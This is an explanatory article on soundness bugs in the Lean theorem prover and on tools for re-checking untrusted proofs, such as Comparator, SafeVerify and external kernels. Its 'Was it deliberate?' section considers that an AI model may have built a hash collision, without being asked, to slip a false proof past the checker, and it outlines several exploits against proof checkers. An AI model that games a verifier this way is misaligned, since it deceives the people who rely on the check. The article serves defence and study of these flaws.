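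Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. The extracts from Leonardo de Moura's postmortem that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* show that the proof had passed only a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura concluded that independent checkers still work, since it took two unrelated bugs to defeat them, but that users need current versions of both checkers. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over the kernel's treatment of inductive types.

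The proof also contained two expressions padded so that their hashes collided. A hash is a short fingerprint that the kernel uses to recognise expressions it has seen before. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the bug's entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, treats the collision as a way to reach the flaw, not as its cause.

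*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), an advisory to a security mailing list, attributes the bug to the kernel not comparing the structure name, while de Moura attributes it to the unchecked phantom argument. De Moura's diagnosis seems better, because any other ill-typed term in place of the projection would also show that the check is missing. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public set of tests for Lean checkers, includes a test based on this bug, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, whose description calls the projection "merely the payload". Of the 19 programs in the results, 15 now reject the test, but the official kernel from version 4.28.0 still accepts it.

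The developers had a fix ready one hour after the report, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 is dated the same day. In the 2 August advisory, Brossard mistakenly wrote that no stable release contained the fix. Unlike #14484, this bug could be used against people who ran Comparator, as the developers warned in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Moving the proof into a separate process doesn't help if the kernel there has the same bug.

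Brossard was more worried about the consequences than Lean's developers were. A hostile package could contain the necessary metaprogram, and every project that imported the package would run it. The highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires a mathematical proof that the implementation corresponds to the specification. Brossard also argued that if somebody had used Lean for such a proof, the certificate would be in doubt until they re-checked the proof with a repaired kernel. He didn't name any affected product.

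### Was it deliberate?

Oddly, one proof exploited two unrelated bugs in two checkers, and accounts differ on how this happened. According to de Moura's postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that several people found such bugs at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

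A participant in a later online debate about Lean's security gave a different account, in which Kumar found the bug and used it as a tongue-in-cheek advertisement for his new company, which relies on a proof checker that he helped write and that has its own correctness proof. Lean's release notes fit this account reasonably well. They credit Kumar with discovering the bug and demonstrating its combination with the nanoda bug.

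The two accounts don't entirely exclude each other. It is hard to see how anyone would construct a hash collision while honestly attempting number theory, so either Kumar or the model was looking for a way around the checker. It is unclear how much of this Kumar asked for. If the model did it unprompted because it couldn't find a real proof, that would be more worrying than a publicity stunt.

### The summer audit

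De Moura said of the Collatz episode, "This is going to keep happening." His team began a wider search for bugs, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI contributed exploits he had generated with the company's internal models.

The first results are in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, which lists 12 changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible soundness bug. Most of the others add checks as a precaution. A patch release eleven days later made further fixes, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

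| Fault in Lean | Fixed in | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| An opaque declaration could contain a leftover assumption | 4.32.1 | Comparator not affected |
| The kernel skipped phantom arguments in nested inductive types | 4.32.2 | Comparator affected; nanoda didn't have this bug |
| The kernel overlooked that some universe levels can turn out to be the level of propositions | 4.33.0 | Comparator affected |
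| A user's names could clash with the names of the kernel's private copies | 4.33.0 | Comparator not affected |
| A soundness problem in the module system | 4.33.0 | Comparator not affected |
| The kernel took a type it couldn't classify for something other than a proposition | 4.33.1 | nanoda accepted the same false proof |
| Answers about equality depended on the order of earlier questions | 4.33.1 | nanoda rejected both known exploits |

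The fault with unclassified types shows why Lean has to keep proofs apart from data. Suppose one proof of "there is a prime number" uses 3 and another uses 5. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, so if users could extract the number from a proof, 3 = 5 would follow. The kernel therefore checks whether a value is a proof before it lets users extract data from it.

The kernel checked whether the value's type was a proposition by computing the type of that type and testing whether the result was the universe of propositions. A specially crafted term made this computation get stuck partway. The kernel should have rejected the term, but it classified the type as not a proposition and allowed the extraction. The developers corrected the function, then found an old copy of the faulty code in another file, next to a comment that the code there should call the function.

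nanoda accepted this false proof as well, although it is an independent program. Unlike in the Collatz case, a single exploit needed no second, unrelated trick. The developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug.

The equality bug came from an attempt to save time. The kernel cached which expressions it had found to be equal, and if a was equal to b and b to c, it treated a and c as equal too. This is mathematically correct, but the kernel's procedure for comparing expressions is incomplete, so it sometimes fails to find that two equal expressions are equal. The kernel might therefore fail to find a and c equal if it compared them directly, but would treat them as equal if it had compared the other two pairs first. Other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same answer every time. Selsam reported the problem, and an OpenAI agent then constructed two different proofs of `False`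 from it, using a recursor whose type didn't match its computation rule. The kernel now stores answers only for the exact pairs it has compared.

Version 4.33.1 also makes the kernel type-check the recursors it generates, which closes the gap Arthur Adjedj noticed in 2024. Nested types also go through the code where Breitner would have bet on a bug at the time. So the developers had a fairly good idea of where the danger was two years before anyone exploited it, but no known bug forced them to act.

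Other fixes in 4.33.1 concern software that the kernel relies on. Lean uses the GMP library for arithmetic with large numbers, and Lean's portable Linux releases included an old version that has bugs in rare cases. The developers switched to GMP 6.3.0 and limited numbers in the kernel to 128 MB each by default, partly to stay within the sizes for which GMP is most used. A memory error in Lean's runtime could also lead to a proof of `False` on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory.

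The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, mentions three soundness issues that adversarial testing with AI found. Some of these are probably issues that 4.33.1 had already fixed, so adding up the numbers in the release notes would count those twice. A false proof can also come from a bug outside the kernel. In the same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a string-handling bug that leads to false theorems only through compiled code.

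### What can bug counts tell us?

The number of known soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel rose sharply between March and August 2026 because more people were looking for them with better tools, not because the kernel had become worse. The phantom-parameter bug, for instance, affects every earlier version of Lean 4. Similarly, Lean 3's clean record means only that nobody reported a bug, and nobody had searched its kernel with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol.

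Comparing different proof assistants by their bug counts is even harder. Rocq has a long list partly because its developers have recorded every critical bug they know of. A project without such a list looks better even if it has had as many bugs. New entries in security databases can also describe old bugs. For example, VulnCheck's advisory *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a fault that Jason Gross had found long before and that the Coq file already listed as unfixed. The fault still affects Rocq 9.2.0.

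The bugs also differ in how easy they are to trigger. Anyone could have triggered the one in Rocq's termination test by writing ordinary definitions. The two Lean bugs from July required a metaprogram, and the Collatz proof needed a rather elaborate one. Even many bugs of that kind may matter less to a mathematician checking their own work than a single bug in the checker's integer multiplication.

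Still, the lists show where bugs tend to occur. In Rocq they cluster in fast evaluation and universe levels. In Lean several of the recent ones involve inductive types, and others universe levels or shortcuts for comparing expressions. HOL Light keeps almost all of this out of its kernel. That supports Lawrence Paulson's view that systems like Lean put too much into theirs, though it doesn't show that smaller kernels are free of bugs. Paulson wrote on Machine Logic that, for all he knew, a monstrous new bug might turn up the next day. Makarius, who maintains Isabelle, has told its users that no prover with the LCF architecture has ever been completely correct, and that anyone whose work depends on complete correctness should think again.

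The best argument for trusting proof checkers despite their bugs has always been that honest users hardly ever run into them. Schmalz (2012) asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether stronger guarantees of soundness made a difference in practice, and Paulson replied that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover. The false proofs that came out in the summer of 2026 don't contradict this, because they came from people or models that were looking for bugs. But the estimates in Rocq's file are about the risk of hitting a bug by chance, so they don't apply to an author who tries thousands of unusual terms until the checker accepts one.

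Paulson's reply also mentioned that he had seen unrealistic models, incorrect axioms, and proofs of irrelevant properties many times. A kernel with no bugs would accept all of these.

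## Which axioms can a proof depend on?

Of the faults Paulson mentioned, incorrect axioms are the easiest to look for, because Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. A chapter of the reference manual, Lean's *Axioms*, gives their types, which look like this without the implicit arguments:

```
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
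Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

### What the three axioms allow

Propositional extensionality (`propext`) is the axiom that two propositions are equal if they imply each other. A user who has proved that "P or False" is equivalent to P can replace one with the other inside any larger formula.

`Quot.sound`, or quotient soundness, lets users treat different objects as the same. For example, someone who only cares about remainders on division by 7 can form a new type in which 3 and 10 are equal. In the notation above, r is the relation "has the same remainder as", and `Quot.mk r a` is the class that contains a. `Quot.sound` is the rule that makes the classes of 3 and 10 equal. Lean's other built-in rules for such classes would hold even if every class had only one member, so the developers don't count them as axioms.

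Quotient soundness also implies that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, as the chapter "Axioms and Computation" of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains. The proof puts functions that agree on every input into the same class. A class can then be applied to an input, since all its members give the same result. Applying the class of f to every input gives back the function f, and the same holds for g. If f and g agree on every input, their classes are equal by quotient soundness, so f and g are equal too.

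`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has an element and returns an element of that type. No program could do this, because a proof of existence in Lean carries no information about which element exists. Lean therefore requires users to mark a definition as `noncomputable` if it uses `Classical.choice` to produce data.

Together, the three axioms imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition p is either true or false. This result is known as Diaconescu's theorem. Let U contain the value "true", and also "false" if p holds. Let V contain "false", and also "true" if p holds. Choice picks an element u from U and an element v from V. Either p holds, or u is "true" and v is "false", so u and v differ. If p holds, U and V have the same members, so they are the same set and choice picks the same element from both. Therefore, if u and v differ, p is false.

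### How strong is Lean's logic?

The Lean manual describes these axioms as known to be consistent. The evidence comes from Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, which compares Lean's logic with ZFC, the set theory that most mathematicians accept as a foundation. The comparison requires inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets below an inaccessible cardinal form a model of ZFC.

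Carneiro proved in his thesis that Lean is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with an infinite list of axioms stating, for each whole number n, that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist (abstract reproduced in Broekhoff, 2025, *Don't trust, verify*). He interprets each type, including each proposition, as a set. Each of Lean's universe levels needs a collection of sets big enough to hold everything users can build at that level, and the inaccessible cardinals supply these collections.

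No weaker assumption of this kind would be enough, because Lean can construct models of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro wrote Lean's set theory libraries partly to show this, according to *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis* (2019).

Two theories can be consistent or inconsistent together without proving the same theorems. In *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, Rute (2025) wrote that he had thought the answer was yes but was having second thoughts. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) has since proved that Lean and ZFC with these inaccessible cardinals agree on every statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Any single Lean proof needs only finitely many of the cardinals. So if someone proves Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean from the three axioms, a proof also exists in ZFC with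 some finite number of inaccessible cardinals, though perhaps not in ZFC alone. The axiom list doesn't show how many are needed, because universe levels are part of the logic.

### Why nobody can prove Lean consistent from inside

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory with mechanical rules can prove its own consistency if it can handle ordinary arithmetic. Lean can express the claim that its logic has no proof of `False`, but deriving that claim in Lean from the standard axioms would show that Lean is inconsistent. Even without Gödel's theorem, such a proof wouldn't be reassuring, because an inconsistent logic could also prove its own consistency.

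Gödel's theorem also explains why Carneiro needed an infinite list of axioms. Suppose he had instead used the single axiom that, for every n, there are n inaccessible cardinals. One could then prove that the whole list is consistent, and therefore that Lean is. Lean's consistency is a statement about whole numbers, so if Lean could prove every such statement that this stronger theory proves, it would prove its own consistency.

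A stronger theory can prove a weaker one consistent. For example, *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that a type theory like Lean's, with excluded middle but without choice, proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. But relying on such a proof requires trusting the stronger theory. Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for almost a century without finding a contradiction, which is the main reason to believe Lean's logic is consistent.

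Carneiro's proof also doesn't apply directly to the current version of Lean. As he explains in *Lean4Lean*, nested inductive types and a new rule for comparing structures change the theory significantly. Rute credits a later dissertation with extending the result to Lean 4, but Carneiro says only that it covers some of the changes.

Carneiro also found a mistake in his thesis, in the proof that any two types of the same term are equal. He had sorted derivations into numbered layers to avoid a circular argument. The proof requires that substituting a term from layer j into one from layer i give a result no higher than the larger of i and j, but the result can be as high as i + j. The consistency proof still holds, because the thesis also describes a way to construct the model without relying on the equality of a term's types. But proving that Lean's type checker is correct requires at least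 some form of that property, which Carneiro now lists as a conjecture.

### Gaps and home-made axioms

People writing a long proof in Lean usually put `sorry` wherever a piece is missing, and Lean accepts it with a warning. The `sorry` keyword uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies an element of any type and therefore a proof of any proposition. Lean also uses `sorryAx` when a proof contains errors. The warning appears only at the gap, so if theorem B uses theorem A and the proof of A contains `sorry`, the editor still shows the blue double check mark next to B.

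The command `#print axioms B` reveals the gap. It prints the name of every axiom that the proof of B uses, directly or through other theorems. If it prints no axioms other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the proof has no gaps and no extra assumptions of this kind. Researchers often report the command's output in their papers. *ZFLean* (2026), which describes a framework for doing set theory in Lean, reports that its results depend only on the three standard axioms.

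Users can also declare axioms of their own. Lean checks only that the axiom is a well-formed statement, since no program can decide in general whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. The Lean manual gives an example of a plausible axiom that isn't, adapted here:

```
axiom map_commutes {α β : Type}
  (f : {γ : Type} → List γ → List γ) (g : α → β) :
  f ∘ List.map g = List.map g ∘ f
```

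Here f is a function that works on lists of any type, such as reversing a list or dropping its first three elements, and g converts elements from one type to another. The axiom is that converting every element with g and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and then converting. This is clearly true of reversing. In many programming languages it is true of every such f, because f can't depend on the type of the elements. Philip Wadler's 1989 paper *Theorems for Free* made the principle famous.

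In Lean, excluded middle makes this axiom false. Since every proposition is true or false, there is a function f that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. This function exists even though nobody can compile it. Suppose a list has one element of type `Unit`, which has only one value, and g converts that value to the number 42. Applying g first produces a list of numbers, so f then returns the empty list. Applying f first leaves the list unchanged, and g then turns it into [42]. By the axiom these results are equal, so the empty list equals [42], which proves `False`.

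Anyone who prints the axioms of a theorem that relies on this will see the name `map_commutes` but not its statement, and even experts who look up the statement might find it reasonable.

### Assumptions that are not axioms

A theorem can also include an assumption as a hypothesis. "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X" may be a perfectly good theorem, and its axiom list won't mention the Riemann hypothesis. In this example the assumption is obvious, but it could also be inside a definition:

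```
structure PerfectHash where
  hash : List Bool → Fin (2 ^ 256)
  no_collisions : ∀ x y, hash x = hash y → x = y
```

A `PerfectHash` is a function that turns any string of bits into one of 2^256 values, together with a proof that no two strings give the same value. No `PerfectHash` exists, because there are infinitely many strings and two of them must share a value. Someone might still prove that a security protocol is safe for every `PerfectHash`. The theorem would be vacuously true, and one could prove just as easily that the protocol is unsafe for every `PerfectHash`. `#print axioms` would list nothing unusual for either proof.

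Assumptions are still better stated as hypotheses than as axioms. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a real hash function has to prove `no_collisions`, and will find that they can't. If `no_collisions` were an axiom, nobody would have to prove it, even though it is false.

### Letting compiled code do the calculation

Some statements can be settled by running an algorithm. One of the manual's examples is that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Lean's tactic `decide` has the kernel run the algorithm by rewriting expressions step by step. This can be very slow, and it can also get stuck, because the kernel has no rule for simplifying certain expressions that involve `propext` or function extensionality. Compiled code does not get stuck on these expressions, because the compiler removes all proofs before the program runs.

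The tactic `native_decide` therefore compiles the algorithm and runs it. If the answer is "true", the kernel accepts this result without repeating the calculation and checks only that the theorem follows from it.

Lean used to have a general axiom for accepting results from compiled code, and the kernel ran that code itself while checking. The axiom list of such a proof contained `Lean.trustCompiler`, which is mathematically trivial and exists only as a marker. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a different method, which Lean has used since version 4.29.0. The tactic now runs the program before the kernel checks the proof and adds a new axiom stating the result. Each calculation gets its own axiom, so a reader can see exactly which results a proof takes from compiled code.

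Anyone who accepts such an axiom has to trust Lean's compiler and the runtime system that executes the program. They also have to trust every hand-written replacement for a library function, because Lean doesn't check that it agrees with the original definition. If a replacement and the original ever give different answers, a user can prove one answer through the kernel and the other with `native_decide`, and then derive `False`. A malicious author can do this without finding an existing bug, by attaching a wrong replacement to a function of their own.

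Honest mistakes of this kind happen. Irving (2025) reported in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* that, in a test version of Lean 4.25.0, compiled code returned 1 for the largest 64-bit number, which the kernel correctly computed as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Henrik Böving posted a fix within five hours.

Floating-point numbers could become another source of such mistakes. Until recently, Lean's logic contained no description of them, so compiled code had nothing to contradict. Lean's developers have now added a mathematical model and compared it with the native implementation on test cases. If the two differ on an untested case, `native_decide` might be able to prove `False`.

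### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, after Anthropic had announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Lean 4.33.1 displayed blue check marks beside it, but the proof relied on a bug that the company's researchers had found with GPT-5.6 while trying out a new method of code review.

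The bug was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece starting at an enormous position far beyond the end of the string, Lean's mathematical definition correctly gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. The researchers used ordinary evaluation to prove that the piece is empty and `native_decide` to prove that it contains the words "a truly marvelous proof", a contradiction from which Fermat's Last Theorem follows.

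The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the release candidate 4.34.0-rc1 contains the fix. It was also a memory-safety problem, which the developers fixed about three hours after the report. They took five days to remove the remaining difference between the definition and the compiled code.

Unlike with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the kernel made no error here. It correctly derived Fermat's Last Theorem from a false axiom, which `#print axioms` lists as `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, after the three standard ones. Anyone who followed the developers' advice to check this list, rather than looking only at the check marks, would have noticed the axiom.

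### Which axioms do people allow?

| Entry in the list | What the proof relies on | Typical policy |
|---|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | Lean's usual mathematics | Accept |
| `sorryAx` | A gap or an error | Reject |
| A name containing `native_decide` | Compiled code that the author chose | Mathlib forbids it |
| A name containing `bv_decide` | Lean's compiled certificate checker | Axiom Math rejects it by default |
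| `Lean.trustCompiler` | Compiled code, mostly in older versions | Treat like the two rows above |
| Anything else | An axiom that somebody declared | Read it |

Rothgang (2025) pointed out in *Linter for native_decide* that Mathlib's automatic tests didn't yet enforce the library's ban on the `native_decide` tactic, and wrote a check that does. Kyle Miller warned that it is hard to find every use by searching the text, because users can invoke the tactic in several ways. Eric Wieser preferred to check the axioms of the whole library at once.

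For competitions with large prizes, Lean's developers recommend Comparator with external checkers. This effectively rules out `native_decide`, because an external checker doesn't have Lean's compiler and can't repeat the calculation. Axiom Math's tool for verifying submitted proofs also rejects axioms that come with the problem statement unless the user allows them. If the user does, the proof must declare each axiom it uses with the same name and type as in the problem statement, so nobody can swap in a stronger one.

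Lean's developers defend compiled evaluation mainly for `bv_decide`, a tactic that proves statements about fixed-length strings of bits, such as 32-bit numbers. An external program called a SAT solver does the search and produces a certificate, which a compiled Lean program then verifies. Kim Morrison explained in reply to Breitner's announcement that users need to trust the code that verifies the certificates, but not the solver.

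The developers consider `bv_decide` generally trustworthy because it always runs the same code, which they have examined, whereas with `native_decide` the person writing the proof chooses what to run. This distinction is reasonable, but a compiler bug could still affect the certificate checker. People who prove things about machine code may accept that risk, since they often have to trust a compiler elsewhere, but mathematicians have less reason to accept it.

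Rocq's users make similar decisions, though they have no standard set of three axioms. VST's *AXIOM BASE*, a file from a Princeton project for verifying C programs, records a policy that Appel, Zhong Shao and Xavier Leroy discussed in 2007. They wanted to use as much classical logic as possible and still turn their definitions into efficient programs, so they left out any form of choice that, like Lean's, produces data. Rocq treats the rules for floating-point arithmetic as axioms, and `Print Assumptions` lists them. But Rocq's fast evaluators are part of the kernel, so using one in a proof doesn't add an axiom.

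All these policies require an accurate list of axioms. According to Lean's release notes, a bug made `#print axioms` miss axioms referenced only in other axioms, so the list for a theorem proved with `native_decide` could lack `Lean.trustCompiler`. The developers have fixed this, but a hostile metaprogram in the file could still change what the command prints.

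## How are Lean proofs re-checked when the author is not trusted?

Building a Lean project runs its author's code with the reader's permissions, so a hostile file can misreport its axioms or store theorems that the kernel never checked. It can also change the statement the reader wanted proved, or replace Lean itself with a program that accepts everything, in which case a successful build is no evidence that the original statement was proved.

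The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest author may make mistakes and use buggy tactics, but is trying to produce a valid proof. A malicious author tries to trick the user, exploit bugs or take over the system. The developers count AI-generated proofs as malicious until somebody has reviewed them. A model without bad intentions can still find loopholes by trial and error.

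### From the build to SafeVerify

If the author is honest, building the proof and listing its axioms are usually enough to catch gaps, faulty tactics and extra axioms. But both checks run in the same process as the author's code.

The next level of checking is lean4checker. When Lean builds a file, it stores the definitions and proofs in a compiled `.olean` file. lean4checker reads this file and replays it, passing the stored declarations through the kernel again without rerunning the tactics that produced them. If a metaprogram added a theorem that the kernel never checked, the replay exposes it. The replay also catches accidental bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, for example when Lean processes several proofs in parallel. The developers recommend running lean4checker automatically as part of a project's regular tests.

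lean4checker confirms only that the stored proofs prove the stored statements. In *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a forum thread, Jason Rute noted that it doesn't check axioms and that it would pass a project from which the author had removed the theorem in question.

A theorem can also have a different meaning from the one it appears to have. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line file that appears to prove 1 + 0 = 0. The first line makes the plus sign stand for multiplication of natural numbers, so the theorem is really that 1 times 0 is 0. The build succeeds, neither lean4checker nor the axiom list reveals anything wrong, and Lean prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. The kernel correctly accepted a valid proof of a true statement.

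To catch this, a tool needs a trusted copy of the statement to compare with. SafeVerify, whose maintainer posts as GasStationManager, takes two compiled files, the submission and a reference file that contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. It replays the submission through the kernel and checks that the submission proves the statement in the reference file. Rute's theorem would fail, because the reference file uses ordinary addition. SafeVerify also rejects definitions marked `unsafe`, which let programmers override Lean's type system. However, it still has to load a compiled file that hostile code may have written.

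### How Comparator works

Lean's developers wrote Comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems. It treats both the author's source code and compiled files as hostile. Its documentation, *Comparator*, describes the procedure.

Someone the reader trusts first writes a challenge file. For the theorem about addition it could consist of one line:

```
theorem addition_commutes (m n : Nat) : m + n = n + m := sorry
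```

The author supplies a solution file with the same theorem as the challenge file and a complete proof. A settings file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms that the proof may use. The challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy, and Comparator can't check whether the challenge states what its writer meant.

Comparator builds the challenge file and exports the result as text. It then builds the solution inside a Linux sandbox called landrun. The author's code can read any file on the computer, but it can write only to the project's build directory and to `/dev`, where Linux keeps its device files, and it can't access the network. Comparator exports the challenge first because the solution's code could overwrite the compiled version. For the same reason, it is unsafe to build the solution on that computer before running Comparator.

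The program lean4export then turns the compiled solution into text as well. In the export format, every part of every expression has its own entry, and entries refer to one another by number. James Hanson, a regular on the Lean forum, mentioned in Breitner's thread that the export of `Nat.add_succ`, a lemma in the commutativity proof, is 572 lines long, including the definitions it relies on. Such a file is very hard to read, but it contains no code to run and no memory addresses.

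lean4export has to open the hostile compiled file, so it runs in a sandbox too. If the file managed to take control of the exporter, it could change the text that comes out. This would gain the attacker little, because Comparator checks whatever text it receives.

Next, Comparator compares the two statements. The statement of `addition_commutes` refers to `Nat`, addition and equality, whose definitions refer to other declarations. Comparator follows all these references and requires every declaration it reaches to be the same in both exports. It also compares the basic declarations that have a special meaning for the kernel, whether or not the statement uses them. For instance, the kernel has built-in routines for arithmetic, so an author could otherwise derive `False` by altering the definition of addition in the solution.

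Comparator then works out from the exported text which axioms the proof uses. The author's metaprograms can't interfere with this step to falsify the list. If the settings permit only the three standard axioms, a proof with a gap fails this check.

As its last step, Comparator replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel within its own process. The developers consider this safe because the worst remaining danger is a bug that makes the kernel accept a bad proof, and using a separate process would not prevent that. Users can also have Comparator run nanoda, another kernel, on the same export, so that a false proof has to get past both.

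The sandbox is probably the weakest of the remaining assumptions because it is ordinary system software. The command that Lean's developers recommend already includes a workaround for a vulnerability in landrun, which they expect Linux 7.1 to fix. Users don't have to rely on the sandbox to contain the build if they obtain the solution fully compiled and haven't run its code on the checking machine.

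Some challenges ask for a definition as well as a proof, and these need another check. In the developers' example, a challenge asks the solver to settle the Riemann hypothesis by supplying a proposition, which should be `True` or `False`, and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. A solver could instead supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so the developers insist that a person or another program inspect the definition.

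### Hanson's malformed number

On 4 January, Hanson (2026) posted a short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, and its axiom list contained only `propext`, but Comparator rejected it.

Hanson had used unsafe code to make a negative number pass as a natural number, and a metaprogram to put the result into a definition. The kernel's fast arithmetic routines assume that any natural number they receive is properly constructed, and nothing checks this. The routines calculated that the malformed number was neither at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor greater than it. Every natural number is one or the other, so Hanson could prove `False`, and from that Fermat's Last Theorem.

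A compiled `.olean` file is roughly a copy of Lean's memory, so it preserved the malformed number exactly. lean4checker and SafeVerify loaded the number and passed it to the kernel, which repeated the error. SafeVerify should have detected the unsafe definition, but it checked for such definitions only after the replay, which had skipped them. Its maintainer moved the check ahead of the replay within six hours of Hanson's post.

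The export format cannot represent a malformed number. lean4export printed Hanson's malformed number as 4,294,967,296, a valid natural number, and Comparator constructed a new number from that text. Since 4,294,967,296 is less than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, one of the two contradictory claims was now false, and the kernel rejected the proof. Comparator needed no special check for this attack, because converting the number to text and back removed the malformed object.

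Hanson wasn't sure whether to call it a soundness bug. He described the proof as valid "in the same sense that missingno is a real pokemon", referring to a glitch in the Pokémon games. GasStationManager thought that a kernel with its own arithmetic ought to be robust to bad numbers. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied that the number was beside the point, because an attacker could craft a compiled file whose expressions point to the wrong parts of memory, and no kernel can check every memory access it makes. He described everyday Lean as a fast path for well-meaning users and suspected that the Rocq kernel could be attacked similarly.

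Böving's argument is convincing. SafeVerify's fix stopped Hanson's proof, but any checker that loads compiled files remains vulnerable to similar proofs. SafeVerify's developers can keep fixing individual cases, or they can avoid loading compiled files, as Comparator does.

Vlad Tsyrklevich asked in the same thread who needs this much protection, apart from AI companies worried about a model gaming its proofs. He was more concerned about his own computer, because people open a Lean proof in an editor to read it properly, and the editor runs whatever code the proof contains. An attacker could infect a Mathlib reviewer's computer this way and then reach everyone who trusts that reviewer's code. Comparator's sandbox limits the damage from a proof submitted for checking, but most people read proofs without a sandbox.

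### Other kernels

If Comparator uses only Lean's kernel, it still accepts any proof that exploits a bug in that kernel, so the reader needs a second kernel. Lean 3 had external checkers, which are separate programs that re-check exported proofs without running the code that produced them. *Lean4Lean* recounts that these checkers stopped working with Lean 4, whose developers had redesigned the whole metaprogramming system. As late as September 2023, Lean's developers knew of no complete replacement.

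Chris Bailey's nanoda has since filled the gap. It reads the same export format that Comparator uses, so Bailey did not have to handle Lean's syntax or tactics. When Hanson asked why nanoda was almost twice as fast as the official kernel, Bailey explained that it has only one job, so its data structures and memory management can be simpler.

In January 2026 Joachim Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs checkers on a public collection of exported proofs. It had five checkers in February. By 28 November it had 36 entries in 14 programming languages, including COBOL, Fortran, x86-64 assembly and the typesetting language TeX. By then it had 277 tests: 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases in which a checker may answer either way.

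Fifteen of the 36 entries, including the official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Another twelve accepted none of them, but declined to check some, crashed or ran out of time. The remaining nine accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. Writing the tests had already exposed faults in nanoda and lean4lean by February. A perfect score means only that a checker avoids the faults somebody has thought to test for, so even the official kernel may still have bugs.

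The largest test, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, is an export of all of Mathlib, totaling 112.1 million lines and 5.9 GB. Twenty-five entries accept it. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes, and the fastest entry, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. The Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions a program executes, assuming six billion per second, so that results from different computers are comparable.

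A checker can be fast, or be described as sound, and still accept invalid proofs. The Python checker rpylean checks Mathlib in 96 seconds but accepts four of the invalid proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes another entry as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but that program accepts two invalid proofs.

### Which kernels are independent?

A checker derived from another's code can inherit its bugs. Mario Carneiro derived lean4lean directly from the official C++ kernel, and according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it probably shares some bugs with that kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". The value of lean4lean lies in the attempt to prove it correct. It rejects seven valid proofs that the official kernel accepts, so it isn't an exact copy.

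By contrast, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* presents Bailey's program as an independent checker with a different approach. Others have made forks, or modified copies, of his code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a fork that represents variables differently. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes another that skips some comparisons between proofs to save time, and which was in an earlier version of the Arena but not in November's. A fault in a part of nanoda that the forks left unchanged would affect all of them.

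The checker kiota was written from scratch. An export file states the definition of each inductive type and how its recursor computes, and a careless checker might accept a false statement there. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* explains that kiota derives some of this information itself.

| Checker | Language | Origin | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
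| Official kernel, 4.35.0 | C++ | Lean's developers | 97 | 33.7 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | Port of the official kernel | 97 | 40.3 min |
| nanoda | Rust | Independent | 97 | 16.0 min |
| nanobruijn | Rust | Fork of nanoda | 97 | 13.1 min |
| kiota | Rust | From scratch | 95, with 2 declined | 36.8 min |

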